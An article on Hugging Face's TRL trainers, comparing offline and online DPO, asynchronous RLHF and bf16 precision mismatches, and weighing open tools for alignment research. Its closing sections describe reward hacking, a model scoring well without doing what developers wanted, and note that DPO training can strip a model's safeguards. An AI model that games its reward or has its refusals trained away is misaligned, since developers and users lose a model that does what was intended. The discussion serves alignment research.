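Hugging Face tested the trainer on TL;DR at three sizes, starting from the SFT and reward models that Huang and colleagues had released with their PPO reproduction. These are the win rates against the human-written summaries, with GPT-4-0613 (the June 2023 version of GPT-4) as the judge:

| Model size | SFT | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 21.0% | 42.2% | 54.2% |
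| 2.8B | 27.0% | 51.7% | 74.6% |
| 6.9B | 31.6% | 70.1% | 79.6% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO at every model size, by 9.5 to 23 points. The documentation gives full commands for the online runs but not the offline ones, and there is only one result for each model and method. This makes it hard to tell how well the offline baseline was tuned.

The choice of judge matters here too, and no constant correction would convert one judge's scores into the other's. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the SFT models scored 33.0% at 1B and 41.5% at 6.9B, which is 10 to 12 points higher than with GPT-4-0613. Online DPO scored higher than with GPT-4-0613 at 1B (62.6%) but lower at 6.9B (74.2%). Its improvement over SFT at 6.9B is therefore about 33 points with GPT-4o mini, compared with 48 with GPT-4-0613.

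A shared starting point allows a rough comparison with the other trainers. The 1B SFT model scores 21.0% here and 21.3% in the RLOO launch post, which suggests the judging was similar. On that basis, RLOO's 40.1% at 1B is well below Online DPO's 54.2%, but at 6.9B RLOO's 78.7% is about level with Online DPO's 79.6%. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, PPO's 64.7% at 1B is close to Online DPO's 62.6%. The 62.6% comes from 1,000 comparisons, so chance could move it by about three points either way.

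### Why online training does better

It isn't obvious why Online DPO outperforms offline DPO. Its reward model learned from the same kind of human comparisons that offline DPO trains on directly, so it shouldn't contain any information that the comparisons lack. The policy may learn more from its own responses, or a separate reward model may extract more information from the comparisons than DPO does.

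Huang and colleagues had already found evidence for the second answer. They trained DPO models and reward models on the same 92,858 TL;DR comparisons, in the same order and with the same learning rate, and tested how often each agreed with human raters on new pairs. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than the reward models at all three model sizes and across four random seeds.

They suspected three causes. The reward model's loss applies only at the EOS token, while DPO's applies to every token. DPO's loss also includes $\beta$, which the reward model's does not. Finally, DPO may be harder to optimize, because a reward model can change its score a lot by adjusting its final layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. With their $\beta$ of 0.05, raising a response's implicit reward by 1 means making it about 485 million times as likely relative to the reference model.

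The shared learning rate kept the comparison simple but may not have suited DPO. It was six times the peak rate used for Zephyr, so tuning it might close some of the gap.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) used Pythia models and a single set of preference pairs to compare offline DPO with iterative DPO, which samples new responses in rounds. Iterative DPO did better, and its separate reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, both at estimating preference probabilities and at judging newly generated responses.

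They then added a reward model to offline DPO without any new sampling. Their method trains the reward model first and uses its probabilities as targets, so the policy might learn that the flatmate summary wins 73% of the time, not just that it won. This performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time. However, the preference labels in their controlled tests came from another reward model of the same general form as the one they trained, and human preferences may be harder for a reward model to fit.

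But new responses do seem to help on their own. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with offline and online DPO, using the same source of labels for both. The only important difference was that offline DPO used responses from the starting model, while online DPO used responses from the current one. On Math500, a set of math problems with answers that a program can check, offline DPO raised accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7% and online DPO raised it to 58.7%. On AlpacaEval, adjusted for length and judged by GPT-4-1106, offline DPO scored 53.2% and online DPO 83.1%. The math result is cleaner because it involved no reward model. In the chat experiments, responses grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, although the team corrected for this when choosing checkpoints.

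Online training doesn't always beat offline training. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, offline DPO gained about 0.6 over the baseline and held it, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and was much less stable. *CroCo* explains this as a feedback loop in which the policy keeps finding and exploiting the reward model's biases. That is plausible, and it resembles the collapse of Huang's two 1B PPO runs. But a separate reward model doesn't always cause this problem, because Lanchantin and colleagues used one for their chat experiments and online DPO did much better there. The quality of the reward model on the text in question probably matters more.

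### Asynchronous RLHF

The main drawback of online training is that it is slow. Each round of training has to wait for the policy to generate text, and the next round of generation has to wait for the training to finish, so hardware often sits idle. Slow generation software adds to the delay. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Asynchronous RLHF* that vLLM, a library built for the task, generated text 12 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard library with a 7B model.

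They solved this by running generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. While the policy trains on one batch, a copy of it generates the next, but this means each batch comes from a slightly out-of-date policy. The method therefore depends on how much of this "off-policy" data an algorithm can tolerate.

To measure this on TL;DR, the team had the policy generate $N$ small batches at once, then trained on them in sequence. The data is always current with $N = 1$, but the last batch is 63 updates old with $N = 64$. PPO did best with current data, but both PPO and RLOO got much worse as the data aged. Online DPO held up best and was the only one of the three to learn a reasonable amount at $N = 64$.

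Part of the reason may be the contrast between a better response and a worse one. The advantage disappeared when the team trained the policy to imitate only the better of its two responses, much as imitating the top-rated responses had failed to improve Zephyr. Larger policies were also less affected by old data, but larger reward models made no difference.

In the full asynchronous system, the data was only one step old. The team tested it on a chatbot built from Llama 3.1 8B and on grade-school math problems with a 1B model:

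| Task | SFT | Synchronous Online DPO | Asynchronous Online DPO | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, win rate judged by GPT-4o | 31.8% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 38% |
| Math, accuracy | 40.3% | 52.2% | 52.6% | 41% |

Noukhovitch and colleagues report these gains as 38% and 68% faster, and suggest that asynchronous training may suit reasoning tasks especially well. But the first figure is the reduction in time and the second is the increase in speed, and the two gains are nearly equal when measured the same way. The synchronous baseline was also fairly simple, and the team say well-optimized synchronous libraries would probably outperform their setup.

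The paper lists each author's contributions. Noukhovitch led the project, proposed the idea and ran the TL;DR experiments. Huang wrote key parts of the asynchronous training code, and he wrote the code for the large-scale experiments and ran them. He also proposed basing the design on Cleanba, a distributed reinforcement learning platform he and others had published in 2023. Ai2's open-instruct library later adopted the one-step version, and Ai2 used it to train its Tülu 3 models.

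Later work supports the finding that training can use somewhat outdated responses. Lanchantin and colleagues tried refreshing the model that generates responses only once every 100 updates. On Math500 this scored 58.9%, as good as refreshing it after every update. For open-ended chat, the same interval made training too unstable, but refreshing every 5 or 10 updates worked about as well as fully online training.

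Asynchronous training has since become more important, partly because reasoning models write long answers. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one answer in a batch can take far longer to generate than the rest. The weakness that Noukhovitch and colleagues saw in PPO and RLOO also affects newer methods. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), Luke Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that with very old data, a few responses dominate each update in REINFORCE and GRPO. They shrink the learning rate when this happens and use a baseline designed for old data, which kept training stable with responses up to 128 steps out of date.

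## Do open, well-tested tools matter for alignment research?

Huang's public case for this kind of work is mostly about engineering. In 2023, Huang and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's old RLHF code because OpenAI had tested it well, and they wanted to give other people a checklist and a short, readable version. In their ICLR abstract, they described RLHF's implementation details as "often overlooked". Hugging Face launched the RLOO trainer hoping to make model development more transparent and online methods easier to try. Neither the post about the rebuilt code nor the RLOO launch post discusses how to keep powerful AI systems under human control.

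The argument that these tools help alignment research therefore has to be pieced together from his work. It depends on three claims, listed here from most to least supported by evidence: that details missing from papers change results, that fair comparisons need implementations someone has checked, and that shared tools let more people do alignment research.

### Details that change results

The difference between two versions of the Adam optimizer shows how much can depend on one line of code. Huang's team saved the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's program and trained on the same data with each version. After two epochs, PyTorch's Adam had made one token 1.8 times as likely, while the largest increase in OpenAI's run was 1.2 times. Rewriting Adam with TensorFlow's formula reduced the 1.8 to 1.25.

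Such details are sometimes harmless, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will matter. The smallest GPT-2 model performed about the same with either version of Adam. With the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's Adam made early training much rougher, which a test on the small model alone would have missed. In one run, the KL divergence reached 17.5.

### The precision problem

The best evidence comes from a problem that Hugging Face described in the RLOO launch post and that researchers were still working on in late 2026.

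Language models are mostly trained in bf16, a 16-bit number format that covers a huge range but keeps only two or three significant digits. The older fp16 format has a smaller range and more precision, and fp32 uses 32 bits. In RLHF, the code that generates responses often differs from the code that computes the training update. The two do the same calculation in different ways, so they round differently and give slightly different probabilities for the same token.

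PPO's clip depends on the ratio between those probabilities. Before the first update, the ratio should be exactly 1. Hugging Face measured it for 18 tokens:

| Format | Next number above 1 | Standard deviation of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 1.0000001 | 0.000007 |
| fp16 | 1.00098 | 0.004 |
| bf16 | 1.0078 | 0.051 |

Even with bf16, every token's ratio was between 0.89 and 1.10, well inside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. But RLOO treats a whole response as one action, so it multiplies the ratios of all the tokens and the errors build up. Hugging Face reported that clipping removed the gradient for about 3% of each batch in PPO and 20–40% in RLOO. If RLOO makes only one update per batch, it should lose none. Taking more gradient steps on each batch barely changed RLOO's clipping rate, which suggests that the cause was rounding rather than real changes in the policy.

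The launch post's worked example is wrong, however. It gives one response a ratio of 12.19, far outside the clipping range, but the calculation adds up ten log-probabilities from generation and only nine from training. The extra token's log-probability of −2.58 inflates the ratio about 13-fold. Over the nine matching tokens, the ratio is about 0.98, so clipping has no effect.

This weakens the illustration, but not necessarily the rates, which Hugging Face measured in training. If each token's error were independent and as large as the bf16 row suggests, the log-ratio over a 50-token summary would have a standard deviation of about 0.36, and 57% of summaries would fall outside the clipping range. Clipping cancels the gradient for only about half of those, depending on the sign of the advantage, so about 29% of all summaries would lose their gradient. This is a rough estimate based on 18 tokens,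 but it falls in the middle of the reported range.

Later studies made the problem look more serious. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed much of the instability in reinforcement learning for language models to bf16 and recommended returning to fp16. The switch made training faster and more stable with several algorithms and model families. When they varied only the precision a finished model used to answer questions, its scores hardly changed, so the damage seems to happen during training. In the launch post's results 16 months earlier, the error with fp16 was about a twelfth of the error with bf16, which pointed to the same remedy.

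*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the cleanest test. It introduced a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit and compared it with vLLM, the standard generator, using plain REINFORCE, which has no clipping. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the vLLM run deteriorated after step 280, and its score on a set of competition math problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The run with the exact generator reached 0.534. Only the generator differed, so tiny numerical disagreements between vLLM and the trainer were enough to ruin the run.

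TRL's developers ran into the problem again while building an asynchronous GRPO trainer. In *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a very easy task, in which shorter responses earned more reward and the best policy was to stop immediately. When the trainer computed in fp32 and the generator in bf16, the model barely learned, and its reward stayed between −101 and −96. When both used bf16, the reward rose from −109 to −20.

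Increasing precision on one side had made things worse because the two sides no longer agreed. The team called the cause "phantom clipping", in which the clip cancels the gradient for tokens whose probabilities have not really changed. Learning recovered when Dirhoussi and colleagues removed the precision gap from the ratio and left the rest of the fp32 calculation unchanged. This GRPO failure is essentially the one Hugging Face had described for RLOO.

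Matching the trainer and the generator may hide a lag between their weights. The trainer keeps its weights in fp32 and rounds them to bf16 whenever it sends them to the generator. A weight of 1.0 has to move by about 0.004 before the rounded copy changes, which takes about 3,900 steps at a learning rate of 1e-6. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that only 0.4–0.5% of the rounded weights changed per step in a 1.7B model, so the generator was 50 to 150 steps behind the trainer. The usual check cannot detect this lag because it compares two sets of probabilities that both come from the rounded weights.

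Gao and Gao fix this by rounding the weights up or down at random, so that the rounded weights are right on average, and by computing the training loss on the same rounded copy that generates the responses. In 25 matched pairs of runs, the fix did better by more than a point in 18 and worse in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points.

Zhang, Li and colleagues suppressed the mismatch late in training just by lowering the learning rate, and concluded that it can't be only static rounding noise. Gao and Gao agree that a lower learning rate reduces the mismatch that standard checks measure, but found it also increases the hidden lag, because rounding discards more of the updates.

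TRL's GRPO trainer now corrects for the mismatch by default, according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*. The trainer weights updates by the ratio between its own probabilities and the generator's, and it can cap extreme ratios or discard the updates they affect. Qi and colleagues object that such corrections add about 25% to the compute needed for training and still optimize the model for the training code, even though people will run it with the generation code.

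In these studies, failing runs were made to work without a new algorithm, which is strong evidence that unreported details matter.

### What a check can miss

When researchers compare two methods, a bug or bad tuning in one of them distorts the result, as may have happened to PPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. This is less likely if they use implementations of both methods that someone has already checked against known results.

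A good final score is weak evidence that an implementation is correct. In its launch post, Hugging Face took RLOO's high win rate as a sign that the trainer worked, but it also reported that RLOO was losing the gradient on at least a fifth of its data. Huang's 2023 comparison with OpenAI's recorded data was a much stricter check, and it exposed an optimizer difference that might never have shown up in a final score.

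Standard training graphs can also mislead. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports a GRPO run in which the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps while the measured KL divergence from the previous policy looked normal.

*TRL v1.0* (2026), Hugging Face's announcement of the library's first major release, describes plans for automatic warnings to help users spot such failures. In one sample warning, 43% of updates fall outside the clipping range, and the suggested fix is a lower learning rate. With phantom clipping, this could be the wrong advice. Dirhoussi and colleagues' mismatched run failed at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ but converged at 10⁻⁵.

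Another weakness is that widely used tools can all contain the same mistake. Gao and Gao examined six open frameworks, including TRL, and all six rounded the weights in the same way, so agreement between them would have been no evidence that the rounding was harmless. But a fix in a shared library reaches everyone who updates it, and outsiders could find the problem only because the code was open.

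A more basic objection is that Huang's tests may have little bearing on current models, because they used small models, a single summarization task and AI judges. I think this is a serious problem for the rankings of PPO, RLOO and Online DPO, which already change with the judge and the model size. It is less serious for the findings about bugs, since the rounding problem that Hugging Face noticed in work on Reddit summaries reappeared in much larger models doing competition math.

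### How widely people use TRL

Hugging Face released TRL v1.0 on 31 March 2026, with more than 75 post-training methods and about 3 million downloads a month. It compared the library with several rivals:

| Library | Downloads per month | GitHub stars | Infrastructure burden, as rated by Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 | Low |
| veRL | 101,600 | 20,200 | Very high |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 | Low |
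| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | High |

TRL has about 30 times as many downloads as veRL but fewer GitHub stars, so at least one of these numbers is a poor measure of popularity. Download counts include installs by automated systems that reinstall a package every time they run, and by people who install TRL only because another program, such as Unsloth or Axolotl, needs it. Hugging Face says the library's full reach is hard to measure.

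Downloads also don't show what people use the library for. Better evidence would be safety studies that list TRL in their methods and whose training would have been hard to do without it. Hugging Face's *Examples* gives some idea of the uses TRL's developers have in mind. Most of the worked examples are about math, games, tool use or images, and the closest to a safety example trains a vision-language model to hallucinate less.

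The more convincing argument is that open tools make experiments cheaper. TRL runs on a single GPU, and some of its example notebooks run on Google's free Colab service. A student can therefore test how a change in the preference data affects a small model without first building a training system. This probably lets more people do alignment research, but no one knows how many more.

TRL is less suited to the largest models. Hugging Face says TRL can train across several machines but has no built-in tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers between GPUs. People have tested veRL on models with 671 billion parameters. This limit matters less for research on medium-sized models, and the RLOO documentation includes a recipe for a 72B model on five machines with eight GPUs each. But a safety problem that appears only in the largest models would be hard to study with TRL. Even researchers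 working on numerical mismatch often chose other tools. Qi and colleagues used veRL and Oat, and the exact generator was built on veRL.

### Where Huang's trainers stand now

Since Huang wrote his trainers, much of the field has moved to GRPO and to verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks answers rather than a model of human preferences. His RLOO trainer is part of TRL's stable core. Its code now matches GRPO's almost line for line in many places, and the introductory example in Hugging Face's RLOO documentation trains a model on math problems with an automatic checker. Hugging Face's mid-2026 list of trainers marks his PPO and Online DPO trainers as experimental, so any release may change or remove them without notice.

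When Hugging Face released version 1.19.0, the newest as of early December 2026, it announced that the asynchronous GRPO trainer was now stable. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues had tried asynchronous training with Online DPO two years earlier. Huang is still seventh in the library's suggested citation, which now has twelve names.

Preference tuning is still useful alongside verifiable rewards, because a program that can check the answer to an equation can't easily check whether a reply is honest or advice is harmful. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made GRPO famous, learned mainly from rule-based rewards, but its developers added a final stage of reinforcement learning on human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness.

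### From working tools to safer models

A trainer that works perfectly will still optimize whatever preferences it is given. Zephyr, for example, became more helpful without any training for safety. If the reward is flawed, a better optimizer may exploit the flaw faster. So good tools don't make models safe, and their value for safety has to come from what researchers can learn with them.

Reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, is a central concern in alignment. The precision studies are relevant because a numerical bug can produce similar symptoms.

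Gao and Gao trained a model on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match people with their attributes. With ordinary rounding, accuracy peaked at 57% and then fell to an average of 33%, while the responses grew until many hit the length limit. Penalizing responses that hit the limit did not prevent the collapse, which suggests that the reward was not causing it by encouraging long answers. With the new rounding method, three of four runs finished between 62% and 70%, although the fourth dropped to 34% near the end.

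A researcher who did not know about the rounding could have published this as a finding about rewards. The best reason to think that well-tested tools matter for alignment is that they help researchers distinguish the effects of a reward on a model from those of a bug.

Open tools also help people who want to remove a model's safeguards. TRL's license allows any use, and the DPO trainer works the same way whether the preferred answer in each pair is the careful one or the harmful one. One could argue that taking TRL away would stop few people, because the DPO loss is short and other libraries include it. But that argument also weakens the case for TRL's benefits, because safety researchers could manage without it for the same reasons.

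The two groups need different things, though. Someone who has trained a model to stop refusing can check whether it worked by asking the model a few questions. A researcher who claims that one training method produces more honest models than another has to rule out bugs in the code for both, so it matters a great deal whether someone has tested that code.
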